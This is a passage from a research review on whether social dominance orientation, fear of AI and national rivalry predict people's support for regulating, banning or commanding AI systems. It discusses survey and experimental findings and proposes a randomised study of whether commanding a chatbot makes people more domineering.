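(−0.14 − (−0.18 × 0.47)) / (1 − 0.47²) = −0.055 / 0.779 ≈ −0.07.

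Controlling for fear roughly halves the relation between wanting bans and seeing less need for advocacy. Adding the remaining controls, including mind perception, reduces it to −0.03.

Before adjustment, neither support for bans (0.00) nor threat (−0.01) correlated with expecting cruelty. The small positive coefficients appear only when comparing people who are alike in other respects, such as how much mind they see in AI, so they do not mean that supporters of bans, as a group, expect people to treat AI worse. To explain these coefficients, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that more cautious respondents may recognise that building sentient AI could lead to cruelty, which would be a humane reason for wanting a ban.

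In the same data, perceived threat from AI shares 22 percent of its variance with support for the bans, conservatism about 3 percent (r = 0.17), and mind perception little more than 1 percent (r = −0.12). Support for the bans is therefore associated mainly with fearing AI, and only weakly with seeing it as mindless. AIMS does not measure social dominance orientation (SDO), so these results do not test its role, but any such role would have to be weighed against fear of AI, which is a much more obvious motive.

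### National samples and Prolific

Much of the research on attitudes to AI relies on Prolific, which supplied the 283 Americans in the direct test of SDO. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to their usual national sample. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics, but the two samples still differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. Support for banning sentient AI was 57 percent on Prolific, nine points below the national figure.

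| Average score, 2024 | National sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Mind of current AI (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for particular kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AI (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Support for policies and action to protect AI (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| Support for the three bans (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Feelings of threat (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

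Prolific users were more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the national sample. Sixty-four percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the national sample. Their lower moral concern is therefore surprising, since liberals and people with more exposure to AI usually show more of it.

The researchers used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate how much of the gaps such differences explained. This method divides the gap between two groups into a part predicted by their different make-up and a part that is not. Demographics and experience with AI accounted for only 4 percent of the gap in moral concern and 8 percent of the gap in support for bans. For the treatment of sentient AI, the figure was −120 percent, because the Prolific sample's make-up predicted a score about 0.23 points higher than the national sample's, but its actual score was 0.19 points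 lower. Researchers therefore cannot turn a Prolific result into a national one by adjusting for politics or familiarity with AI.

Prolific users scored lower on every measure in the table, including those that should move in opposite directions if caution comes at the expense of moral concern. One possible reason is that members of ordinary survey panels are quicker to agree with any statement, which would raise their scores for rights, bans and threat together. This would not directly explain their higher ratings of AI's mind, which respondents gave on a slider from 0 to 100, although careless answers near the middle of the slider might. Pauketat and colleagues leave the cause open and point to factors they did not measure.

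The comparison concerns averages, so it does not show that Prolific gives the wrong correlation between SDO and moral concern for AI. A sample can be too sceptical about AI on average and still rank its members correctly. A national panel is not necessarily better for estimating the correlation. If its members are more inclined to agree with any statement, correlations between scales made up of similarly worded statements will be too high, even when the averages match the country better. Scales that balance favourable and unfavourable statements, such as the SDO questionnaire, largely avoid this problem.

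## Dominance orientation and support for controlling AI

In the clearest evidence available, people with a high social dominance orientation (SDO) want less regulation of AI companies. If the wish to control AI came from a desire to dominate, they should want more control of every kind. Most studies that measure SDO, however, look at something other than control, such as how people share money with an AI or what they think of ChatGPT.

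### Regulating developers

Pierce Veitch, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, psychologists at the University of Kent, studied why people accept weaker safety rules for AI. They summarise four studies from the US, the UK and Australia in the EASP conference programme. Their starting point is that governments increasingly describe AI development as a race between countries, and use the fear that a rival will win to justify weakening regulation.

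In the first study, 913 people reported how far they saw AI as a realistic threat (to a group's safety or resources) and as a symbolic threat (to its values or way of life). Support for deregulation was higher among people who felt threatened by other groups and among people who trusted AI. It was also higher among people who scored high on SDO or on collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to recognise it.

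Veitch and colleagues seem to have published only this summary, which gives no coefficients, so the link with SDO could be strong or weak. But its direction is clear, and is the opposite of what the claim about domineering attitudes implies.

Rivalry between nations could explain the result. A person who thinks their country belongs above others may see advanced AI as a way to keep those countries below it. This person has a reason to oppose safety rules, because the rules slow down companies at home but not foreign ones.

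This explanation combines approval of hierarchy with loyalty to one's own group, two attitudes that Ho and colleagues tried to separate when they revised the SDO scale. They are hard to tell apart in rich, allied countries that expect to benefit from the existing order. A survey in a country that expects to lose the race would be more informative, because nationalists there should still want to catch up, but people who approve of hierarchy in general would have less reason to.

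A dislike of government intervention could also produce the result, even if no other country were building AI. Separate scores for the two components of SDO would help distinguish this explanation from rivalry. The dominance component should be the better predictor of support for deregulation if rivalry is responsible, and anti-egalitarianism should be the better predictor if a dislike of intervention is.

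Veitch and colleagues then tested whether talk of an AI race changes people's views. In two studies with a total of 762 people, messages stressing the threat of other groups developing AI made participants feel more threatened but did not increase their explicit support for deregulation. In the last study, with 595 people, such messages made participants more willing to accept the revoking of safety rules. This effect appeared in milder reactions than explicit support, such as tolerance of the decision and opinions of the leader.

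Most of the British public rejects the trade-off when asked about it directly. In Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 38 percent agreed with accepting lighter rules to keep pace with other countries on AI. In the same research, 89 percent agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27 percent agreed with both statements, which is most of those who accepted lighter rules. Many people who want to keep pace with other countries apparently do not see themselves as giving up on safety.

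Personality research also fits the idea that people high in SDO want less regulation. Jovančević and colleagues cite a study that found more support for strict AI regulation among people high in agreeableness, neuroticism and honesty-humility. People high in SDO tend to be low in agreeableness and in honesty-humility, which is a reluctance to exploit others or to feel entitled to special status. The link with neuroticism, a tendency to worry, suggests that fear is another motive for supporting regulation.

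This evidence doesn't establish how people high in SDO want to treat AI systems themselves. Someone can want companies to be free of safety rules and also want every system they build to obey its owner without question. A person who values AI as a weapon against rivals has good reason to want it obedient.

Researchers should therefore not average questions about different kinds of control into one score. Suppose that SDO correlates at −0.20 with support for regulating developers and at 0.20 with support for making AI obey. If answers to the two questions have the same variance, their average will have zero correlation with SDO, and SDO will seem unrelated to support for control.

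### Shutting down, restricting and banning AI

A search of the published research found no survey that measured social dominance orientation (SDO) or speciesism alongside views on shutting down, restricting or owning AI systems, or demanding obedience from them. It also found none that measured either one alongside support for banning sentient or smarter-than-human AI. It is therefore unknown how SDO relates to support for controlling AI systems or limiting their creation.

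The nearest evidence concerns authoritarianism. Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, surveyed 1,027 people in Germany and found that authoritarians were ambivalent about AI. According to a summary by Jovančević and colleagues, authoritarianism was weakly associated with positive attitudes to AI in self-driving vehicles and strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI in surveillance. Authoritarians appear to welcome AI when it helps the authorities control people, which would not show up in a survey that measured only whether they liked or feared AI.

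In *Artificial intelligence*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) related British views on AI and its regulation to two political scales, left–right and libertarian–authoritarian. Neither scale can substitute for SDO, because a libertarian may oppose regulation out of a dislike of state power, while a person high in SDO may oppose it because it holds back the strong.

People's attitudes to human groups can also affect how they control AI in practice. In another study in the EASP programme, Terence Dores Cruz and colleagues asked people to review an algorithm's recommendations about financial support for locals and immigrants. Across three experiments and 115,940 decisions, reviewers often left the algorithm's errors uncorrected or made them worse. Democrats and Republicans were biased in different ways. Rewarding accuracy or clarifying the instructions helped only modestly, mainly among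 Democrats.

These reviewers had control over an AI system, but they were deciding how much help immigrants should get. Someone high in SDO might overrule such a system often because they think it gives too much help to a low-status group. A researcher who only counted how often people overrule an AI could mistake prejudice against immigrants for a wish to dominate machines.

For bans, the AIMS data allow a rough guess about how large a correlation to expect. Conservatism correlated at 0.17 with support for the three bans in AIMS. If SDO correlates at 0.50 with conservatism, and nothing else connects it to the bans, it should correlate with them at

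0.50 × 0.17 ≈ 0.09.

A survey would need nearly 1,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation this small, far more than the 283 in Pauketat and Anthis's survey.

Rivalry could cancel or reverse even this small correlation, probably more for some bans than others. A smarter-than-human AI could give a country a military or economic advantage, but sentience would give it no obvious one. People high in SDO should therefore be more opposed to a ban on smarter-than-human AI than to one on sentient AI. The wording also matters, because a ban that binds every country removes the reason to fear falling behind, at least for people who trust rivals to obey it. The AIMS item on sentient AI is about a global ban, which most Americans with an opinion support.

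### Sharing money with an AI

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Economists use it to measure generosity. In *We, Them, and It*, Weiß, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) thought it might also bring out social dominance, since one player holds all the power.

Weiß and colleagues recruited 95 people, 91 percent of them women, with an average age of 22. Participants filled in the full 16-item SDO questionnaire and then played the dictator, making five offers of 0 to 5 euros to each of four recipients. For a student, the recipients were a high-school graduate (lower status), another student (equal), a doctoral student (higher) and an AI. For someone with a job, the three humans were an apprentice, another worker and an executive. The researchers expected people high in SDO to give less to recipients below them and more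 to those above. They expected the AI to receive least, whatever the dictator's SDO.

| Recipient | Average offer (euros) | Correlation between offer and SDO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status | 4.16 | −0.40 |
| Lower status | 3.69 | −0.28 |
| Higher status | 3.58 | −0.32 |
| AI | 1.32 | −0.13 |

The AI received the least. But people higher in SDO gave less to all three humans, including the one with higher status than them, and the correlation was strongest for the one with equal status. This looks more like selfishness or competitiveness than a wish to keep inferiors in their place. Weiß and colleagues describe it as dominance that applies regardless of the other person's status.

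They report that SDO lowered offers in general, by 0.45 euros for each extra point on the scale. This average hides a difference between humans and the AI. In their model, the effect of SDO on offers to the AI was 0.29 euros less negative than its effect on offers to humans. If *h* is the effect for humans, of whom there were three, then

(3*h* + (*h* + 0.29)) / 4 = −0.45,

so *h* is about −0.52. Each extra point of SDO therefore took about 52 cents off the average offer to a human and 23 cents off the offer to the AI.

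The effect on the AI could easily be zero, since with 95 people the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of −0.13 runs from about −0.32 to 0.07. The effect could also be larger than it looks, because participants gave the AI so little that those high in SDO had little room to give less. As a share of the average offer, the drop for the AI (23 cents, about 18 percent) was no smaller than the drop for a human (52 cents, about 14 percent). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

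The evidence is firmer that generosity to people hardly predicted generosity to the AI. Offers to the three humans correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.67, but with offers to the AI at only 0.10 to 0.20. In Pauketat and Anthis's factor analysis, concern for robots and AI was also largely unrelated to concern for people.

Giving an AI nothing is also poor evidence of a wish to dominate it because, as Weiß and colleagues point out, giving money to an AI makes no rational sense. They find the average of 1.32 euros given to the AI surprisingly high, and suggest that psychology students may have guessed what the study was about. They also consider the study a pilot because the sample was small, mostly female and low in SDO, with an average of 2.62 and a standard deviation of just 0.83.

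### Mistreating robots

Cruelty to a robot would be more direct evidence of a domineering attitude than stinginess, but most research on it studies how onlookers react. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot, and measured their anger and their moral values. Whether viewers extended moral consideration to the robot depended on how human it looked.

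However, a humanlike design does not always lead to better treatment. Weiß and colleagues cite a dictator game experiment in which people gave less to a humanoid robot than to more technical-looking ones.

Some exploratory evidence links how distressed people feel when they watch a person abuse a robot or another human to their support for social stratification, their hostile sexism and whether they have been victims themselves. Since some viewers saw a human victim, the link may reflect how people react to violence more than how they regard machines. Feeling little distress also doesn't mean that someone would abuse a robot.

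PsyPost's *Sexist men show a greater interest in robosexuality, study finds* quotes the suggestion that how people treat a robot may reveal how they treat those "they view as below them". The research it covers measured interest in sexual relationships with robots, not how people treat them. Men with low SDO were more interested than women with low SDO, but men and women with high SDO did not differ. If this interest came mainly from a wish for a submissive partner, one would expect men high in SDO to show more of it than others.

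### Attitudes to ChatGPT

Jovančević and colleagues predicted that people high in SDO would think worse of AI in general and of ChatGPT. They reasoned that such people might resent a tool that reduces inequality, or might rank humans above AI as they rank humans above animals. But they admitted that the opposite was possible, because people high in SDO also tend to be more selfish and might like a tool that helps them get ahead.

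The study tested this prediction with a path analysis, a set of regressions fitted together, run separately for about 340 women and 132 men in Serbia. The coefficient linking SDO to positive attitudes towards AI in general was 0.16 for women and 0.17 for men. Only the women's result was statistically significant, because the sample had far more women. In both groups, people higher in SDO seem to have liked AI slightly more, which contradicts the prediction.

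The sex difference comes from one outcome, the belief that ChatGPT harms people's ability to think. Higher SDO predicted more of this worry among men (0.22) and less among women (−0.11). Jovančević and colleagues did not test whether the two coefficients differ. A rough calculation from their p-values suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand.

That figure is too optimistic because the researchers began with a model containing every possible path and then removed those that were not significant. With so many paths, some will appear significant by chance. They describe the analysis as exploratory and call for others to replicate it.

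Jovančević and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their second study. Among 117 Serbs, SDO had no significant effect on any attitude. Among 112 Germans, people with higher SDO were less inclined to see ChatGPT as a useful personal assistant (−0.23). The samples were small, and the researchers combined men and women, so opposite effects in the two sexes could have cancelled out.

Measurement is an even bigger problem. Jovančević and colleagues used only three items for SDO, with a reliability of 0.36 in the first study. They defend the scale on the grounds that its items correlate with one another at 0.15 on average, which they consider adequate for such a short scale. But reliability follows from the number of items and their average correlation:

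(3 × 0.15) / (1 + 2 × 0.15) ≈ 0.35.

The average correlation therefore reflects the same weakness. With a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation would be at most 60 percent of the true one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of SDO.

The most relevant of the four attitudes to ChatGPT is the belief that it is a danger to humanity, since people who believe this have an obvious reason to want AI controlled. SDO did not significantly predict this belief in any of the groups. Authoritarianism did among the Serbian women, though weakly (0.13). If people high in SDO do want more control over AI, this study gives no reason to think they want it because they fear AI more.

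### Dominance or fear of harm

Fear of harm is a much better documented motive for wanting control. In AIMS, support for the bans correlated mainly with feeling threatened by AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the reasons against developing advanced AI that people found most convincing involved human extinction, humans becoming enfeebled and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which may have influenced the reasons it offered. It also cites a March 2025 YouGov survey in which 74 percent of American adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, while 37 percent were concerned that it could end the human race.

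Concern about concentrated power is close to the opposite of SDO. Someone who dislikes hierarchy among people has good reason to want strict rules for companies that could come to dominate everyone else. This may partly explain why participants lower in SDO tended to support deregulation less in Veitch and colleagues' first study.

An experiment also suggests that fear can increase support for regulation. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who read news about technology's impact on jobs with a placebo group. The news had only modest effects on average, but it had a strong effect on people who knew more about technology, perhaps because they found the threat easier to picture.

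Survey researchers need to ask what people are afraid of, because fear of AI itself goes with support for bans, while fear of a rival group's AI goes with support for deregulation. Fear of AI is also related to views about its moral status, since people who find AI threatening tend to be more substratist.

Some treatment of AI fits neither motive. In another set of experiments in the EASP programme, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht asked why people punish AI. When participants thought about AI wrongdoing in the abstract, their first instinct was to penalise its creators. When they had dealt directly with an AI that did something wrong, they preferred to take tokens away from it rather than reform or deter it, even though they knew it would not notice. This resembles the wish for revenge people feel towards one another, and it does nothing to prevent harm. Counting support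 for punishing AI as support for control would therefore mix this motive with the other two.

The usual questions cannot separate dominance from fear. Marta, the invented respondent who scores low on SDO but worries about dangerous systems, wants engineers to be able to switch off every powerful AI. A man who thinks machines should be subordinate to people might want the same. To tell them apart, a survey would have to vary how dangerous a system is separately from whether it obeys. It could describe a program that follows every order, including an order to design a weapon. It could also describe a household robot that sometimes refuses instructions but has never hurt anyone and, according to independent tests, never could.

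| System described | Control wanted out of fear of harm | Control wanted out of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient and harmless | Little | Little |
| Obedient but dangerous | Much | Little |
| Disobedient but harmless | Little | Much |
| Disobedient and dangerous | Much | Much |

If dominance is the motive, SDO should predict support for restricting the disobedient but harmless robot. If SDO predicts support for restrictions only when the system is dangerous, people high in SDO are probably just more worried about danger. A good survey would also ask how dangerous people think each system is, because someone who wants to restrict the harmless robot may doubt that it is harmless. Many participants in the study of digital humans evidently did not believe what they read.

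Researchers could also ask which of two equally safe ways of controlling an AI that can suffer respondents prefer, if either, when one of them distresses the AI. Fear of harm is no reason to choose the distressing method, and concern for the AI is a reason to avoid it. Indifference would suggest that the respondent gives the AI's suffering no weight, and a preference for the distressing method would be much stronger evidence of a wish to dominate. Researchers could also ask who should hold the off switch. Marta would want someone independent of the company to have it. A person whose main concern is that humans, or their own country, stay dominant has less reason to mind if the company holds it alone.

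## Experiments and repeated measurements

Suppose a survey found that people who give orders to a chatbot all day score higher on social dominance orientation (SDO). Giving orders might have raised their scores. But people who already approved of hierarchy might enjoy ordering a machine about, or senior managers might both use chatbots more and approve more of hierarchy. A survey taken once cannot separate these explanations, however many people answer it.

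Surveying the same people again helps to establish whether commanding AI came before a higher SDO or after it. Researchers can compare people who started with the same SDO and see whether those who commanded AI more went on to score higher. Two rounds are barely enough for this. In *Shaping the Development of Prejudice*, Bratt, Sidanius and Sheehy-Skeffington point out that a change between two measurements can be random, partly because someone with an unusually high score the first time will tend to score closer to the average the next. They recommend at least three rounds. Even then, another event, such as a promotion, could have changed both a person's use of AI and their SDO. Random assignment removes this problem by making the groups alike, on average, in everything except what the experimenter varies.

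### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that varied what 2,702 Americans recruited through Prolific read about an AI. The AI was Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing maths. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

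The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The last two varied both, so that Corion had both capacities, one or neither. Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general, including those on the three bans from AIMS.

The table gives effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. For the last two experiments, the figures are approximate conversions from the F statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report, using d ≈ 2√(F / error degrees of freedom). Asterisks mark statistically significant effects, and a dash means an effect smaller than 0.07 in either direction.

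| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 (254 people) | Autonomy, exp. 3 (741) | Autonomy, exp. 4 (1,451) | Sentience, exp. 2 (256) | Sentience, exp. 3 (741) | Sentience, exp. 4 (1,451) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind | 1.47* | 0.82* | 0.71* | 2.14* | 2.49* | 1.97* |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44* | 0.22* | 0.24* | 0.24 | 0.41* | 0.28* |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33* | 0.14 | 0.18* | 0.26* | 0.26* | 0.24* |
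| AI may harm people | 0.28* | 0.24* | 0.11* | 0.32* | – | – |
| Support for the three bans | 0.12 | – | – | 0.30* | −0.15* | – |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where participants read nothing about whether Corion was autonomous. They seem to have assumed that a sentient Corion would be autonomous, since those who read about the sentient Corion rated it as much more autonomous (d = 1.64). Once Pauketat and colleagues described autonomy separately, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful.

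A meta-analysis pooled 42 effects from the four experiments. Sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). Both averages include ratings of Corion's autonomy and sentience, which served partly to check that participants had taken in the description. Sentience still had the larger average effect when these ratings were excluded.

Most of this lead comes from the ratings of Corion's mind. Averaged over the other four rows of the table, the effects of autonomy and sentience are about equal, at just under 0.2 each. Unsurprisingly, people who read that an assistant has moods agree that it has feelings. Their views on what AI in general deserves changed much less. On the two measures of moral concern, sentience had a somewhat larger effect than autonomy in the last two experiments, averaging about 0.30 against 0.20.

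### Fear and moral concern can rise together

Autonomy increased both fear of AI and moral concern for it, so the two are not opposite ends of one attitude. In the first experiment, it raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and agreement that AI deserves good treatment by about 0.6 points.

The negative correlations between fear and concern in the 2023 AIMS supplement are compatible with this. Some people may be consistently warm towards AI and unafraid of it, while others are cold and afraid. A story about an independent machine could still make both groups slightly more fearful and slightly more sympathetic. The experiments also compare averages, so the people who became more afraid may not be the ones who became more concerned.

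In the fourth experiment, moral concern for AI was lowest when Corion was described as neither autonomous nor sentient, but it was not significantly higher when Corion had both capacities than when it had only one. Autonomy increased concern even among participants who had just read that Corion felt nothing, so doubt about sentience may not be the only reason people withhold concern. However, autonomy also raised ratings of Corion's sentience by about 0.24 standard deviations, so some participants evidently suspected that an autonomous Corion could feel after all.

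Autonomy did not significantly change support for the bans, even though perceived harm and support for the bans correlated at 0.45 to 0.58. That might suggest that fear does not lead people to want bans, but the effect to look for was tiny. In the fourth experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.11 standard deviations. If fear affected support for bans in proportion to their correlation, the expected increase would be

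0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations.

With 1,451 people, the standard error is about 0.05, so an increase this small could easily go unnoticed.

Sentience increased support for the bans in the second experiment, decreased it in the third and did not change it in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news about AI after the release of ChatGPT may explain the reversal. They also suspected that labelling autonomy and sentience separately had conflicted with people's existing ideas, so they removed the labels for the fourth experiment.

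None of these experiments measured support for operational control, and Pauketat and colleagues report no results for SDO. Measures of both would be fairly easy to add, and Corion's decision to read about the wind could be used in place of the household robot that disobeys but harms nobody.

### Taking the perspective of a pig or a machine

In experiments by Ladak and colleagues, imagining how the farmed pig or the brain emulation felt made no overall difference to moral attitudes, though it might be expected to have more effect than reading a list of the being's capacities. Each experiment had one group that imagined the being's feelings, one that stayed objective, and one that received no special instructions.

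This neutral group is needed because a difference between the other two could come from either instruction. Ladak and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies about humans in which staying objective reduced empathy more than imagining increased it. They hoped imagining would increase empathy more for animals and machines, which people do not usually empathise with.

The averages for the pig, all on seven-point scales, show how the instructions could change people's feelings without changing their moral views.

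| | Imagine its feelings | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy while reading | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.03 |
| Felt closeness to the pig | 3.86 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| Moral concern for farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Speciesism | 2.98 | 3.27 | 2.86 |

The groups rank as expected on empathy and closeness, but not on speciesism. Judging by the correlations between these measures, the imagining group's greater empathy and closeness should have made it about 0.28 points less speciesist than the objective group, but it was 0.12 points more speciesist. If empathy and closeness do reduce speciesism, staying objective must have reduced it by about 0.40 points in some other way.

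Ladak and colleagues propose that staying objective improves moral attitudes through a separate mechanism, which roughly cancels out the benefit of empathy and closeness for both the pig and the emulation. Perhaps people who set their feelings aside pay more attention to the facts of the pig's confinement, or apply their principles more consistently.

A simpler explanation is that neither instruction affected moral attitudes. People who already care about pigs probably feel more empathy for a pig when they read about one, so empathy and moral concern would correlate even if a brief increase in empathy changed nobody's views. Arguments may change attitudes more than imagination does, since participants in the persuasion study raised their ratings of digital humans.

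### How much SDO changes

A habit of commanding machines can raise people's SDO only if SDO can change, and people's SDO relative to others changes slowly. Bratt and colleagues measured 453 Norwegian adolescents three times over two years and 748 American university students five times over four years. In both samples, people's SDO rankings stayed much the same, and SDO predicted later changes in feelings towards other groups. *Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Predict Annual Increases in Generalized Prejudice* reports high stability from year to year in a much larger national sample measured ten times.

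Everyone's SDO score can rise while their ranking stays the same. Bratt and colleagues describe a study in which Jewish Israelis answered half of the SDO items while thinking about relations between Ashkenazi and Mizrachi Jews, and the other half while thinking about Jews and Arabs. Scores were higher in the second setting, where both groups of Jews rank above Arabs, but the two halves correlated at 0.56, or 0.72 after correction for their shorter length. If AI raised everyone's SDO together, researchers would see it in the averages but not in the ranking.

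Contact with other groups can also affect SDO. Bratt and colleagues cite research in which SDO fell after a school trip that brought groups together. In a second study by the same researchers, more contact predicted lower SDO three months later (β = −0.17). Prejudice also predicted later SDO (0.22) more strongly than SDO predicted later prejudice (0.09). This suggests that over short periods, SDO may partly result from attitudes to particular groups.

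The finding most favourable to the cultivation claim is that SDO rises even when people are only temporarily associated with a position of high power. Bratt and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Guimond and others for this. Owning an obedient chatbot might have a similar effect if it makes the owner feel powerful, but that power would be over software.

In *People and the Place*, Zubielevitch, Cheung and colleagues studied New Zealanders in jobs that tend to strengthen social hierarchies, such as policing and finance, or weaken them, such as nursing and social work. People in jobs that strengthen hierarchies scored 0.35 points higher on SDO, on a seven-point scale. They then tested whether the type of job predicted SDO one, three and five years later among people with the same initial SDO, controlling for authoritarianism, personality, income and other characteristics.

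| Interval | People | Stability of SDO (β) | Later SDO in hierarchy-strengthening jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,412 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| 3 years | 3,849 | 0.78 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| 5 years | 3,452 | 0.74 | +0.07 |

The five-year difference is only 0.08 standard deviations. People also chose jobs to suit their views. The probability of moving into a hierarchy-strengthening job within three or five years roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in SDO. Similar self-selection would affect a survey of AI users if people high in SDO preferred assistants that never argue.

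The estimate may miss part of a job's influence, because only 70 of the 3,452 people changed from one kind of job to the other over five years. Most participants had probably been in their line of work for some time, and a job might have most of its influence in the first months. Zubielevitch and colleagues also could not assign people to careers at random, so an unmeasured difference between police officers and nurses could explain the result. Researchers could much more easily assign people at random to different ways of using an AI.

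Childhood may affect social dominance orientation (SDO) more than any later habit. Dolan (2025), in *Social dominance orientation emerges in early childhood independent of parental socialization*, reports on research in which children as young as five already had preferences about hierarchy, which seemed to reduce their empathy for lower-status groups. According to Felicia Pratto's 2026 review, children may develop higher SDO by learning to sort people into categories and rank them, or by having parents who stress winning status as a way to gain approval. Giving orders to a voice assistant does not obviously teach either lesson, unless the child comes to see the assistant as a member of a lower-status group.

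### From machines to people

Cultivation need not involve SDO, since someone might become ruder without any change in it. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that how people treat humanlike AI can carry over to how they treat one another. They suggest that a person who sees a chatbot as conscious uses the same mental framework for it as for a human being, so practising a behaviour with the chatbot makes that behaviour more likely with real people. They think society might consider regulating how people treat AI, or how companies design it, whether or not AI is conscious.

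On this account, the danger depends on the user seeing a mind in the machine. Someone who thinks of their voice assistant as an appliance could shout at it without practising anything they would do to a colleague. But people may see minds in machines without realising it. In an online study of 469 people that Guingrich and Graziano describe, participants explained a humanlike AI's behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, but this was unrelated to whether they said it had a mind. So asking users whether their assistant is conscious may not identify the people at risk.

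The evidence for the final step, from AI to other people, is thin. Guingrich and Graziano call it "limited and sometimes indirect", though they think it points to a real effect. Much of the research they discuss measures only how people treat the machine. In one experiment, 48 people watched a film with a robot that brought them food and then asked for help. Those who thought it was acting of its own accord helped it sooner, but this does not show that they were more helpful to people afterwards. Research on moral spillover often examines the reverse direction, as in the Sentience Institute's overview, which considers whether concern for humans and other beings transfers to AI.

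Attitudes can spread from machines to people in at least some cases. Ladak and colleagues cite 2020 research in which negative attitudes to artificial entities generalised to human outgroups. This differs from cultivation, because a person can dislike robots without ever commanding one.

As these papers describe them, none of the studies measured SDO before and after people dealt with an AI. Guingrich and Graziano have since combined random assignment with repeated measurement to study the social effects of companion chatbots, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), cited in PRISM's *AI Companions*. A companion is a very different role from a servant, so even a clear result would not answer the question about commanding an AI.

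### A test of cultivation

To test cultivation directly, researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to different ways of working with the same AI assistant for a month. In the commanding group, the assistant would obey at once, apologise for every fault and accept any reprimand. In the cooperative group, it would do the same tasks equally well, but it could question plans and would ask for reasons, and it and the user would settle disagreements by discussion. A third group would do the tasks with ordinary software. Without this group, a difference between the first two might only mean that cooperation had made people gentler.

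Participants would fill in the full SDO questionnaire a week before the month began, at the end of it and again six months later. The last measurement matters because a brief feeling of power might raise SDO for a day without creating a habit. The researchers should report dominance and anti-egalitarianism separately, since practice at giving orders seems more likely to affect dominance.

They would also need to observe how participants treat people. Before and after the month, in a seemingly unrelated study, each participant could supervise a stranger on a short paid task in which the stranger makes a mistake and raises an objection. Raters who do not know the participant's group would score the participant's messages for contempt, threats and willingness to listen. If the commanders became harsher but their SDO stayed the same, they would have learned bad manners without coming to favour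 hierarchy between groups. If their SDO also rose, the case for cultivation would be much stronger.

The first SDO measurement would also make the study cheaper. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

people, where *r* is the correlation between the first and later SDO scores. Take *d* as 0.08, the five-year difference between the two kinds of job in New Zealand. Without the first measurement, each group would need about 2,450 people. With it, and a correlation of 0.80, about 880 would be enough. A month with a chatbot might well have a smaller effect than five years in the police, in which case even this study would be too small.

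The researchers should compare participants by the group they were assigned to, including those who hardly used the assistant. If they dropped light users, the commanding group might keep more people who enjoy giving orders, a difference between groups that random assignment was meant to prevent. They should also measure how much mind participants see in the assistant, both by asking them directly and by looking at how they explain its behaviour. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, commanding should do the most harm to people who treat the assistant as having a mind.

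This design would still miss a change in norms that affects everyone at once. Researchers could look for such a change by randomly assigning entire offices or schools to one kind of assistant or another and recording how colleagues or pupils treat one another, including those who never use it.
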